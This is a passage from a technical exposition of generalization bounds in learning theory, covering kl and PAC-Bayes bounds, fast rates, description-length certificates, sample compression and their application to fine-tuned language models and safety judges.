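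kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ (C + ln(1/δ)) / n

Seldin also shows that the chance of exactly k mistakes is at least e^(−n·kl)/(n + 1). The exponent is therefore off by at most ln(n + 1), which is about 11 for 60,000 examples, so a tighter inequality for a single predictor could improve the bound very little. Nearly all the slack in the bound comes from the union bound and from C.

### Solving for the test error

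No formula solves the inequality for R, but the largest R it allows is easy to find numerically, because kl(R̂‖p) rises steadily from zero as p increases from R̂ towards 1. Suppose the right-hand side, ε, is 0.01 and the training error is 2%. The limit on R lies between 2% and 100%, so the first guess is the midpoint, 51%. The divergence there is 0.61, far more than 0.01, so the limit is below 51%. The next midpoint is 26.5%, where the divergence is 0.23, still too large. Each step halves the interval, which is 0.1 percentage points wide after ten steps and narrower than 0.0001 points after twenty.

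With 60,000 examples, ε = 0.01 means that C and ln(1/δ) add up to 600 nats. At 95% confidence this leaves 597 nats for C, or about 861 bits, which corresponds to a class of networks with about 27 weights of 32 bits each. Networks that small can't classify digits well, so the table below shows only how the bound changes with the training error.

| Training error | kl bound on the test error | Relaxation | Hoeffding form |
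|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 57.0% | 62.0% | 57.1% |

The Hoeffding form adds √(ε/2), or 7.1 points, in every row. The kl bound adds 1.0 points at zero training error and 7.0 points at 50%, where the variance is largest. It is never looser than the Hoeffding form, because kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)² (Pinsker's inequality). Replacing the divergence with this lower bound and solving for R gives the Hoeffding form, R ≤ R̂ + √(ε/2).

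The third column comes from a different replacement that keeps the dependence on the error rate. For p greater than q, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p). So R − R̂ is at most √(2Rε). This is a quadratic inequality in √R, and solving it and simplifying gives

R ≤ R̂ + √(2R̂ε) + 2ε

At zero training error only 2ε remains, which shrinks like 1/n. As the training error grows, the middle term, which shrinks like 1/√n, becomes larger than 2ε. The formula shows how the bound behaves, but it is always looser than the numerical solution. In the table it is even looser than the Hoeffding form once the training error exceeds 13%.

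The kl bound also allows a larger class. Hoeffding's inequality could guarantee a gap of at most 10% only for networks of up to 54 weights. When the training error is zero, the kl bound gives the same guarantee for C up to about 6,300 nats, which is 9,100 bits or 285 weights.

### Losses that are not simply right or wrong

The kl inequality also holds for losses with any values between 0 and 1, but it can be loose for them because it allows for as much variance as a 0–1 loss with the same mean would have. In Seldin's extreme example, the loss always equals ½, so its average never deviates from ½, but the kl inequality guarantees convergence only at the rate 1/√n.

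Bernstein's inequality uses the variance directly. If the variance of the loss is at most ν, then for one fixed predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(2ν ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

The owner rarely knows ν, but can estimate it from the same training losses. Maurer and Pontil's version of the bound, which Seldin also presents, uses the sample variance instead. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), and its last term is about seven times as large. For a whole class, the union bound again adds C to the logarithm. Because the bound depends on the sample variance, a network with a moderate average loss can have a tight bound if its loss is nearly the same on every example.

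### Relative deviations

For infinite classes, the idea goes back to Vapnik, who divided each predictor's gap by the square root of its test error before taking the supremum over the class. When R is small, √R is roughly the standard deviation of one loss, so the ratio measures each gap in units of that predictor's own noise. Anthony and Shawe-Taylor later improved the constant. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, give the argument in full for two labels. Let S be the average number of patterns of answers that the class produces on 2n examples, and let A = (ln S + ln(4/δ))/n. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies R − R̂ ≤ 2√(R·A), and solving for R gives

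R ≤ R̂ + 2√(R̂·A) + 4A

This has the same shape as the relaxation of the kl bound, with larger constants and with ln S in place of ln|H|.

The proof follows the four steps of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis argument. It uses a second sample of the same size and a coin toss for each pair of examples to decide whether to swap them. A pair affects the difference between the two samples' error rates only if the predictor is wrong on exactly one of its two examples. A predictor that makes 50 mistakes across both samples has at most 50 such pairs, however large n is, so the coin tosses cannot make the two error rates very different.

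Cortes and colleagues found that the earlier published proofs were incomplete. The step that introduces the second sample requires a predictor's error on that sample to be at least its test error R reasonably often. Vapnik and others had assumed without proof that this happens with probability at least ¼ whenever R is above 1/n. Greenberg and Mohri proved this in 2013. Vapnik's ratio is also undefined when the test error is zero, so Cortes and colleagues add a small constant under the root.

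For a class of VC dimension 600 and 60,000 examples, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives A = 6.3%. The bound on the test error is 25% at zero training error and 34% at a training error of 2%. Raising the VC dimension to 100,000 raises the bound at zero training error to 788%.

Another form of the result allows a fixed multiple of the training error. For any v > 0,

R ≤ (1 + v)·R̂ + 4(1 + v)A/v

Apart from the effect of ln S, the last term shrinks like 1/n at every training error. But the term v·R̂ does not shrink as n grows. With v = 1 and a training error of 30%, the guarantee never falls below 60%, however many examples the owner collects.

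### Fast rates

Learning theorists call a bound that shrinks like 1/√n slow and one that shrinks like 1/n fast. With four times the data, a slow bound halves and a fast one falls to a quarter. The kl bound lies between the two. At a training error of 2%, quadrupling the data reduces the gap it allows from 2.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

The best case occurs when some predictor in the class is perfect. Empirical risk minimisation then always reaches zero training error, and the fast rate follows in two lines. A predictor with test error R gets n examples right with probability (1 − R)^n, which is at most e^(−nR). Multiplying by |H| and setting the result equal to δ gives R ≤ (C + ln(1/δ))/n, the sharper finite-class bound that Zhao proves alongside the Hoeffding version. (A later section gives the exact constants at zero training error.)

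Networks train on smooth substitutes for the error rate, and the fast rate for these losses depends on their shape. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, study the excess loss of empirical risk minimisation, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds L*, the lowest expected loss in the class. They call a rate optimistic if it is fast when L* is zero and slows gradually as L* grows. A loss is smooth if its slope changes at a limited rate, as with the squared error. The absolute error is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

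Smoothness helps because a smooth loss that is never negative must be nearly flat wherever it is nearly zero. If it were steep there, it would soon drop below zero. Srebro and colleagues prove that the slope is at most √(4s·loss), where s limits how fast the slope changes. When a predictor has a small loss, changing its predictions slightly barely changes the loss, so the losses of good predictors cannot vary much.

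The table gives their bounds on the excess loss, without constants and logarithms. The middle column is for a class of finite dimension d. In the last column the class may have infinitely many dimensions, but the size of the weights is limited so that its Rademacher complexity is at most √(κ/n) for some number κ. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola.

| Loss | Class of dimension d | Class limited by the size of its weights |
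|---|---|---|
| Limited slope | d/n + √(d·L*/n) | √(κ/n) |
| Smooth | d/n + √(d·L*/n) | κ/n + √(κ·L*/n) |
| Smooth and strongly convex | d/n | κ/n + √(κ·L*/n) |

For a class of finite dimension, a low L* is enough for a fast rate. For a class limited only by the size of its weights, the loss must also be smooth. For example, suppose there are 2n possible inputs, each with its own weight, and the correct answer to each is either plus or minus 1/√n. The training set contains at most n of these inputs, so the learner has to guess the sign for at least half of them. Under the absolute error, the average error on an unseen input is about 1/√n, which is 0.4% for 60,000 examples, even though the class contains a perfect predictor. Under the squared error, the learner can answer zero on each unseen input, which gives an error of only 1/n.

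In the smooth case, the number of examples needed for an excess loss of at most t is proportional to (κ/t)·(L* + t)/t, where L* is the best predictor's loss. If L* is 1.5%, the factor (L* + t)/t is 2 for t = 1.5% and 16 for t = 0.1%. The slow rate, at which the number of examples grows as 1/t², applies only when t is much smaller than L*.

These results describe how the excess loss shrinks but do not give usable numbers. Srebro and colleagues state their main theorem with a constant below 100,000. When s = κ = 1 and the training loss is zero, the explicit constants in their proof keep the bound above 1 until there are billions of examples.

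### Measuring the class only near good predictors

Rademacher complexity, as defined in the last section, has the same weakness as Hoeffding's inequality. It averages, over random signs, the best match found anywhere in the class, and that match usually comes from a predictor with an error rate near 50%, because the losses of such predictors vary the most. Training does not normally return these predictors, but they keep the bounds from shrinking faster than 1/√n. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) measure only the part of the class that contains good predictors in *Local Rademacher complexities*.

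Let ψ(r) be the Rademacher complexity of the predictors whose test error is at most r. Suppose the training error is zero and the owner already knows that the test error is at most r. Then only those predictors matter, and the gaps between their training and test errors are at most a multiple of ψ(r) plus a noise term of order √(r·ln(1/δ)/n). Because the training error is zero, this bound on the gap is also a new limit on the test error, perhaps smaller than r. The owner can repeat the argument with the new limit in place of r, starting from r = 100%, which is always valid. Koltchinskii and Panchenko used this iteration for classes that contain a perfect predictor, and showed that about log₂ log₂ n rounds are enough, which is four or five for 60,000 examples.

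For a class of VC dimension d, ψ(r) is about √(d·r/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 600 and n = 60,000, successive rounds reduce the radius from 100% to 10%, 3.2%, 1.8%, 1.3% and 1.2%. It approaches 1%, where r = ψ(r) and another round changes nothing. This fixed point, r*, equals d/n, whereas the complexity of the whole class is √(d/n), or 10%.

Bartlett and colleagues show how to go to the fixed point directly, without requiring a perfect predictor. They need an upper bound on the local complexity that grows no faster than √r, which guarantees that r = ψ(r) has exactly one positive solution. For the 0–1 loss and any K > 1, their bound has the form

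R ≤ K/(K − 1)·R̂ + c·K·r* + a term of order K·ln(1/δ)/n

In the first version of the theorem, c is 704. It drops to 6 if the class also includes scaled-down copies of every loss function, which usually enlarges the class only moderately. With r* = 1% and K = 2, the middle term is 1,408% when c is 704 and 12% when c is 6. For a class of VC dimension d, r* is of order d·ln(n/d)/n, so the logarithm raises the 1% in the example to 4.6%. ψ depends on the true distribution, but Bartlett and colleagues also prove a version that uses only the training sample and has the same rate.

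If even the best predictor in the class has a substantial error, the losses of predictors near it also have substantial variance, and the fixed point does not approach zero. Studying the difference between each predictor's loss and the best predictor's loss avoids this problem, because two good predictors mostly make the same mistakes, which cancel in the difference. The Bernstein condition formalises this idea and, in its strongest form, requires the average squared difference to be at most a constant times the average difference. For classification, Mammen and Tsybakov showed that a condition of this kind holds when there are few inputs for which the two labels are almost equally likely.

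*Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a learner uses the average of the training draws to predict new draws from a normal distribution with variance σ². The loss is the squared error. Even the best prediction has an expected loss of σ², but the gap between training and expected loss averages only 2σ²/n. A bound that uses the spread of the loss shrinks as 1/√n, while the same bound with the spread of the excess loss over the best prediction shrinks as 1/n.

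### What a low training error cannot fix

C is still calculated for the whole class. For the network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits, C is 2.2 million nats and ε is 37. At zero training error the kl bound is 1 − e^(−37), which is below 100% by less than one part in 10^16. This is lower than the 430% from Hoeffding's inequality, but equally useless.

If we ignore the small term ln(1/δ), the bound on the error rate at zero training error is 1 − e^(−C/n). This is 50% when C is 0.69n, 63% when C equals n, and 90% when C is 2.3n. Guessing among ten labels also gives a 90% error rate. The two figures match because a predictor class of 2.3n nats is large enough to contain one predictor for each of the 10^n ways of labelling the training set. Such a class could fit any labels, so fitting the true ones is no evidence that the predictor will generalise. Once C exceeds n, the bound is above 63% even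 with a perfect training score, and any training mistakes raise it further.

Local Rademacher complexity has the same problem, because restricting the class to predictors with low training error does not exclude those that have memorised the training set. Suppose the class contains a predictor for every pattern of right and wrong answers on the 60,000 images, and we keep only the predictors with a training error of at most r. For any r up to 50%, whatever the random signs, one of these predictors is wrong on a fraction of about r of the images, all of them with a plus sign, so the complexity of the subset is about r. Every r up to 50% is therefore a fixed point, and the iteration that starts from 100% stops at 50%.

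In the random-label experiment, the small Inception network reached zero training error on both the true and the random labels. The kl bound uses only the training error, C, n and δ, so it gives the same number for both runs, as a uniform bound does. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that a complex class may still contain predictors that generalise well, and that a guarantee for the whole class is too restrictive for them. To tell the two networks apart, a bound has to replace C with a term that depends on the particular predictor that training returned.

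## Bounding the error by the description length of the trained network

The kl bound for a finite class has the same C for every predictor, because the union bound gives each of the |H| predictors an equal share of the failure probability δ. The shares can also be unequal, in which case C depends on the predictor and two networks with the same training error can get different bounds.

### Unequal shares of the failure probability

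Before seeing the data, the owner gives every predictor h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights are the prior. Predictor h then receives the share δ·P(h) of the failure probability. For one fixed predictor whose test error exceeds its training error, the chance that kl(R̂‖R) is larger than ln(1/share)/n is at most that share. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor whose test error is above its training error satisfies

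kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

This is the weighted union bound. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) prove its Hoeffding form the same way in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. When every hypothesis has equal weight, P(h) = 1/|H|, the term ln(1/P(h)) reduces to C.

Giving extra weight to a few predictors lengthens the descriptions of the others very little. Suppose half of the total weight goes to a list of 1,000 networks and the other half is spread evenly over all 2^3,200,000 parameter settings. A network on the list then has a description length of ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats. Every other network's description is 0.7 nats longer than it was with equal weights, a negligible increase on 2.2 million nats.

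The guarantee still holds for all predictors at once, but its value now depends on the predictor that training returned. Whoever computes the bound must fix the prior before seeing the data. Otherwise they could train first and then put all the prior's weight on the trained network, which would reduce its description length to zero. A lookup table that stores the training labels would then have a bound close to 0% even though its test error is close to 100%.

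### Short descriptions as large weights

There are too many predictors, 2^3,200,000, to list a prior weight for each, but a code can define the weights. Suppose each predictor has a code word, a string of bits from which a fixed program can rebuild it, and no code word is the beginning of another. If we generate bits by tossing a fair coin, the probability that they begin with a particular code word of l bits is 2^(−l). No sequence can begin with two different code words, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), and P(h) = 2^(−l) is a valid prior. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then l·ln 2, the description length of h in nats.

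A compressed file does not meet the condition on its own, because one file can be the beginning of another. Stating the file's length first solves this. The Elias δ code, a standard way to write whole numbers, needs 11 bits for a length of 80 and 19 bits for a length of 8,000.

Most recent work starts from the Solomonoff prior, which gives h the weight 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h. No algorithm can compute K(h) for every h, but the length of any program that outputs h is an upper limit on K(h), and the bound stays valid when that length replaces K(h).

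Only a tiny fraction of the class can have short descriptions. The weights assigned to the predictors add up to at most 1, so at most e^6,000 predictors (about 10^2,606) can have a description length of 6,000 nats or less. Writing out the raw 32-bit weights of the network in the running example still takes 3.2 million bits, so the bound is as useless as before. A better bound requires a shorter description of the trained network.

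### Memorised labels and learned labels

In the random-label experiment, one architecture fitted both true and random labels. Consider what a short description would mean in the random case. Each of the 60,000 images carries one of ten labels, picked with equal chance. A predictor fixed in advance matches all of them with probability 10^(−60,000). So the total prior weight of the predictors that fit the labels is, averaged over random labellings, at most 10^(−60,000). A quantity that is never negative exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time (Markov's inequality). With probability at least 95%, then, every predictor with zero training error costs at least

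60,000·ln 10 − ln 20 nats

The bound adds ln(1/δ), which is ln 20, and this cancels the −ln 20 in the description length. Dividing by n leaves ln 10, about 2.3 nats per example, so at zero training error the bound is 1 − e^(−ln 10) = 1 − 1/10 = 90%. This equals the true test error, since a fresh random label matches any prediction one time in ten. No code for any architecture can give a smaller bound.

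The 90% figure is also attainable. Given a fixed, numbered list of random functions from images to labels, we can describe a predictor by its number on the list. The first function that fits all 60,000 labels has a number of around 10^60,000, and writing it takes about 60,000·ln 10 ≈ 138,000 nats, or 25 kilobytes.

True labels depend on the images in a regular way, so a predictor that gets them right may have a far shorter description. If the owner can write down the network trained on true labels in 8,700 bits (6,000 nats), the bound is 9.5% at zero training error and 12.5% at a training error of 0.9%. The bound then separates the two training runs, but this depends on someone finding the short description. If the owner stores both networks as raw 32-bit weights, the bound is practically 100% for both.

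### Random predictors and the PAC-Bayes theorem

Many weights of a trained network can change slightly without affecting its answers, so writing them down exactly wastes nats. The PAC-Bayes theorem exploits this slack by bounding a random predictor. Training returns a probability distribution Q over predictors, called the posterior, and the random predictor draws a fresh h from Q for each input. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) David McAllester proved the first theorems of this kind in the late 1990s. In the version that Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, credit to Seeger and Langford, with probability at least 1 − δ, all distributions Q satisfy at once

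kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n

R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the training and test errors averaged over draws from Q. P is the prior, again fixed before the data. KL(Q‖P) is the average, over draws from Q, of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on predictors that P gives little weight. If Q puts all its weight on one predictor h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), which is the description length. For 60,000 examples, the remaining term is 8.8 nats, compared with 3.0 for the ln(1/δ) it replaces.

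The proof has four steps.

1. For one fixed predictor, the average of e^(n·kl(R̂‖R)) over all possible training sets is at most 2 + √(2n).
2. The prior does not depend on the training set, so the same limit holds after averaging over predictors drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, this average over P is at most (2 + √(2n))/δ for at least 1 − δ of all training sets.
3. For any function f and any Q, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Take f = n·kl(R̂‖R). The inequality holds for every Q at once, so Q may depend on the data in any way.
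4. The divergence is convex, so the kl between the averaged error rates is at most the average of the kl.

For neural networks, P and Q are usually normal distributions over the weights. Suppose the prior for one weight has centre w₀ and standard deviation σ, and the posterior has centre w and standard deviation s. The weight then contributes

ln(σ/s) + (s² + (w − w₀)²)/(2σ²) − ½

to KL(Q‖P). If training moves the weight by half of σ and the weight tolerates noise of half of σ, the cost is 0.44 nats, against 22 nats for 32 raw bits. For 100,000 such weights and zero average training error, the bound is 52%. If training moves each weight by only a fifth of σ and the weight tolerates noise of 0.9σ, the cost is 0.03 nats and the bound is 4.9%. Too much noise raises the average training error, so the owner has to balance the two.

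### Computing a certificate

The procedure for a trained network runs as follows.

1. Fix everything that the decoding program may use for free, such as the architecture, the starting weights or a pretrained base model, and the coding scheme.
2. Train the network, usually in a restricted form with few adjustable numbers.
3. Round the trained numbers to a few levels and code them as a bit string, or add random noise to them.
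4. Count every bit that depends on the data. This includes the values of the levels and any settings that the owner chose after looking at the results.
5. Measure the training error of the rounded or noisy network.
6. Solve the kl inequality for the test error.

Settings chosen after the fact are cheap, since choosing the best of a thousand configurations adds only 10 bits.

The centre of the prior matters more. With a prior centred at the starting weights, the description length covers only the change that training made. Centring the prior at zero adds the random starting weights, which hold no information about the data. Prompt tuning shows the effect on a small scale. The predictor is an instruction to a language model, and the prior can be the probability that a language model gives to the instruction's text. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tested this on classifying hateful comments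 in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. The prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a description length of 39.6 nats if the model that supplies the prior is given no text beforehand, and 26.9 nats if it is first given a sentence naming the task. A search that minimised the bound under the second prior found "Is this hate speech?", which has a description length of 17.4 nats. Its training error was 13.1%, its test error 11.2% and its reported bound 47%, at 90% confidence and with 160 examples.

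A search for training accuracy alone found a long prompt with a description length of 83.3 nats. Its training error was lower, at 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%, and the bound on its error with 160 examples is 95%. Madras and colleagues also learned a prior from prompts that had done well in an earlier run, but it gave a looser bound (59%) than the hand-written sentence did.

A prior may also depend on part of the training data, as long as the bound uses only the rest. Suppose the trained network takes 6,000 nats to describe given its random starting weights, but only 300 nats given a copy trained on half of the images. At zero training error, the bound falls from 9.5% with all 60,000 images to 1.0% with the remaining 30,000.

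Pretraining on part of the training data can leave little learning for the bound to explain. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) pretrained a small convolutional network on 20% of their MNIST training images and a larger network, ResNet-18, on half of their CIFAR-10 training images. They then trained a small add-on on the remaining images, rounded it and coded it. The MNIST add-on took 0.04 kilobytes, and the network had a test error of 0.9% and a bound of 2.5%. The CIFAR-10 add-on took 0.03 kilobytes, and the network had a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%. The add-ons that gave the tightest CIFAR-10 bounds were so small that they barely improved the pretrained network, if at all, so the bound is in effect a test of a network trained on half the images, using images it has not seen.

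The last main choice is how coarsely to round. Zhu and colleagues adjust 3,984 numbers and round each to one of five levels. The five level values take 16 bits each, and four more bits record the choice of five levels from the ten options they tried. An arithmetic code, which uses fewer bits for common levels than for rare ones, then encodes the sequence of levels. In two of their four tasks, over 80% of the numbers fell on a single level near zero, and the sequence took less than one bit per number, compared with three for a fixed-length code.

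Coarser rounding also makes the network less accurate. For example, a network with 60,000 training examples, a training error of 2%, and a total of 600 nats for its description and the confidence term has a bound of 4.7%. If coarser rounding raises the training error to 3%, the bound improves only if the total falls below about 210 nats. With more data, each nat adds less to the bound, so a given rise in training error matters more by comparison. Consistent with this, Lamb and colleagues found that, on average, 2-bit rounding gave the tightest bounds on their two small data sets and 4-bit rounding gave the tightest on their two large ones.

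### From image classifiers to language models

According to Bazinet and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy popularised the PAC-Bayes approach for neural networks in 2017. They added noise to the weights and computed non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues used code length, arguing that a network should generalise well if pruning and rounding its weights shortens its description without hurting its performance. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues combined the Solomonoff prior with training in a low-dimensional subspace, so they only had to encode a short vector. In 2024 they extended the method to language model pretraining, bounding a model's loss in predicting the next token. For this they combined the subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin trainable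 matrices.

Recent work shrinks the adjustable part much further. TinyLoRA fixes the directions in which each weight matrix may change and trains only a few numbers that set how far to move along them. Zhu and colleagues used it on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, which they fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning directly on so few numbers worked poorly, so they first trained a teacher with a much larger adaptor, then trained the small student adaptor to imitate it and rounded the result. The bound depends only on the student, so a larger teacher does not loosen it.

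A language model picks its answers at random, so its accuracy depends on chance as well as on the problem. Zhu and colleagues rewrite the random choice as adding independent Gumbel noise to the score of each possible next token and taking the token with the highest result, which gives exactly the same probabilities. The distribution of the noise does not depend on the model, so each model becomes a fixed function of the problem and the noise, and the weighted union bound applies.

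The four tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. Each had between 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems, and the descriptions took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The bounds here are lower limits on accuracy, at 95% confidence. They are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems and 7,726 bits, the formula gives a gap of 10.9 points. The description accounts for 7.7 points, measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems for 2.2, and the randomness of the answers for 1.0. For database queries, Zhu and colleagues also bounded the average reward, which runs from −1 for a malformed answer to 1 for a correct one. The average reward was 0.04 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after, and the lower bound on the reward after fine-tuning was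 0.56.

The smallest descriptions so far belong to language-model judges, which read a prompt or a response and decide whether it is safe. Lamb and colleagues adapted five such models to four collections of labelled examples. Their most compact adaptor, LoRA-GT, can have a single trainable number per layer of the network. A model with 32 layers needs 32 numbers, which take 64 bits at two bits each. One scale factor for all layers takes another 16 bits, which makes 80. (Previous versions stored one scale factor per layer, and those alone took 512 bits.)

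With 10,000 examples and a training error of 15%, a fixed 80-bit description gives a bound of 19.1%. Prefixing the description with its length and using the PAC-Bayes form of the confidence term raises the bound to 19.6%. The actual descriptions also include a random seed, a flag for the type of compression and up to five bits for the chosen settings.

The table gives the results at 95% confidence for Qwen3Guard-8B, a judge with eight billion weights. Ordinary LoRA adaptors had lower test errors, but their descriptions were so long that every bound was 100%.

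| Data set | Training examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The length of the adaptor's description predicted the tightness of the bound much better than the size of the judge did. Bounds for judges with 0.6 billion weights were about as tight as bounds for judges with eight billion.

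### Describing a predictor by a few training examples

Another way to describe a predictor is to name the training examples that determine it. Suppose a learner draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the positive examples in a plane. Anyone can redraw the rectangle from at most four of these examples, one for each side, without the rest of the training set.

For any fixed choice of k positions in the training set, the rebuilt predictor does not depend on the other n − k examples. Those examples therefore act as a fresh test set for it. The union bound over the possible choices of positions then gives

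kl(R̂‖R) ≤ (ln(n choose k) + b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

Here R̂ is the error on the n − k examples left out, and b is the number of extra bits the rebuilding program uses. If k is not fixed in advance, dividing δ among the possible sizes adds a few more nats. For the rectangle and 60,000 examples, naming four examples takes 41 nats, and the bound is 0.07% when R̂ is zero. Although the class of rectangles is infinite, naming training examples avoids writing down the four corner coordinates exactly, which could take unlimited bits.

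A network can be trained on a subset of the data and tested on the rest. If a network trained on 500 of the 60,000 images classifies all the others correctly, the bound on its error is about 5%. If it needs 5,000 images to do this, the bound is 27%. The Pick-To-Learn algorithm builds up such a subset during training.

Littlestone and Warmuth introduced sample compression in 1986 and asked whether every class of finite VC dimension d allows it. For any training set that some predictor in the class fits exactly, a compressor must select a limited number of examples from which a fixed program can recover the labels of the whole set. The limit must depend only on d, not on the size of the training set. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Moran and Yehudayoff proved the first limit that depends only on d in 2016, but it grows exponentially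 with d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits suffice for every class of VC dimension d. A multi-agent system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously.

The scheme stores most of its examples without their labels. These inputs divide the class into groups of predictors that agree on all of them, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the number of groups grows only polynomially in the number of inputs. From each group, the rebuilding program takes the predictor that comes first in an order fixed in advance. It then uses O(d log d) labelled examples to replay an algorithm that lowers a predictor's weight after each mistake, which determines how much each chosen predictor counts in the vote. The weighted majority vote is right on every training example.

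The difficult part is choosing the inputs so that good representatives come first in their groups. Cai and colleagues choose them in rounds of O(d log d) inputs. Each round either allows the procedure to finish or increases the entropy of a distribution over the groups by a fixed amount. This entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of groups, so O(d log d) rounds are enough. A final batch of O(d² log² d) inputs follows.

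The theorem shows that a class is learnable exactly when it allows compression to a number of examples polynomial in d. It gives no useful guarantee for the running example, because even for d = 600, d² is 360,000, six times the size of the training set. For an arbitrary class, the guarantee it gives is also weaker than the best known one, which needs a number of examples proportional to d. Compression is useful only when a particular network depends on far fewer examples than the general limit allows.

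### Certifying a stand-in or the original

Most of these bounds apply to a different predictor from the network that ordinary training produces. PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy weights cover a predictor that draws its weights at random, and description-length bounds cover a rounded or heavily restricted one. Bounding the error of such a predictor doesn't by itself bound the error of the original network.

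Lamb and colleagues avoid the problem by deploying the compressed judge itself, but it has a higher test error than ordinary LoRA, by 2 to 7 points on BeaverTails. The student models of Zhu and colleagues keep 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, but no guarantee covers the teachers.

Bazinet and colleagues transfer the guarantee instead. Let f be the original network and h the stand-in. The original can be wrong only if the stand-in is wrong or the two give different answers, so

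R(f) ≤ R(h) + probability that f and h disagree

Checking for disagreement needs no labels. The owner runs both networks on fresh unlabelled inputs and uses the count of disagreements to bound the probability. This works for any architecture and any training method, but the inputs must come from the same distribution and must have played no part in training either network. (Another version allows the stand-in to train on them, at the price of counting its description length a second time.)

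Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the network's internal representation. They split the training set into five parts and train five extra networks, each on four of the parts. For each extra network, they classify the images in the left-out part by a vote among their nearest neighbours in that network's last hidden layer. The bound for the original network is the sum of upper limits on the error of the nearest-neighbour vote, the vote's disagreement with the extra network, and the extra network's disagreement with the original, measured on independent unlabelled inputs. The bound has no term for weights or description length, but it requires five more training runs and the unlabelled inputs.

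Than and Phan proposed a bound in 2025 that needs neither a stand-in nor extra training. It requires dividing the input space into regions that don't depend on the training data. Bazinet and colleagues computed the bound for their own networks, using separate data to choose the regions because Than and Phan's method of choosing them gave vacuous results.

| Certificate for the original network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
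|---|---|---|
| Regions of the input space (Than and Phan) | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Stand-in with compressed weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Stand-in with random weights | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Stand-in from Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Stand-in trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Representation (Göring and colleagues) | 2.6% | 12.4% |

The first five rows come from Bazinet and colleagues and hold at 99% confidence for networks with test errors of 0.5% on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR-10. The last row is for other networks, at 95% confidence. The bound from regions is close to the 90% error of random guessing, so it is nearly useless for both networks.

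On CIFAR-10, the stand-in with compressed weights had a bound of 20.2%, so its disagreement with the original network added about 15 percentage points. Transferring the bound works well only if the stand-in is both easy to describe and close to the original, and such a stand-in is harder to find for a harder task. The stand-in that gives the tightest bound is the network trained on a random subset of the labelled examples. Its own bound comes from testing it on the remaining examples and doesn't use description length.

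Each extra network in the representation method is not trained on its left-out part, so its error there directly bounds its test error, generally more tightly than the sum of the first two limits. The nearest-neighbour step is therefore not needed for a tight bound either, but it is useful for diagnosis because it shows whether the network's hidden layer separates the classes.

The extra training runs aren't needed if the representation comes from a network pretrained on other data. With features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, Göring and colleagues obtained bounds of 1.4% on CIFAR-10, where the error was 0.9%, and 23.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where the error was 20.9%. These bounds cover the nearest-neighbour classifier on top of the features, not a pretrained network's own output layer.

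### What a frozen base model leaves out

An 80-bit description of a judge with eight billion weights is possible only because the base model is part of the decoding program. The 80 bits describe how the adapted judge differs from the base model. The bound limits the error of the whole judge on the task, but its complexity term covers only the fine-tuning. It does not explain why the base model's billions of weights, fitted to a huge collection of text, produce anything useful on new examples. The bound is tight when the base model already does the task well and needs almost no adaptation. If the base model does the task badly, a short adaptor leaves the training error high and the bound is loose.

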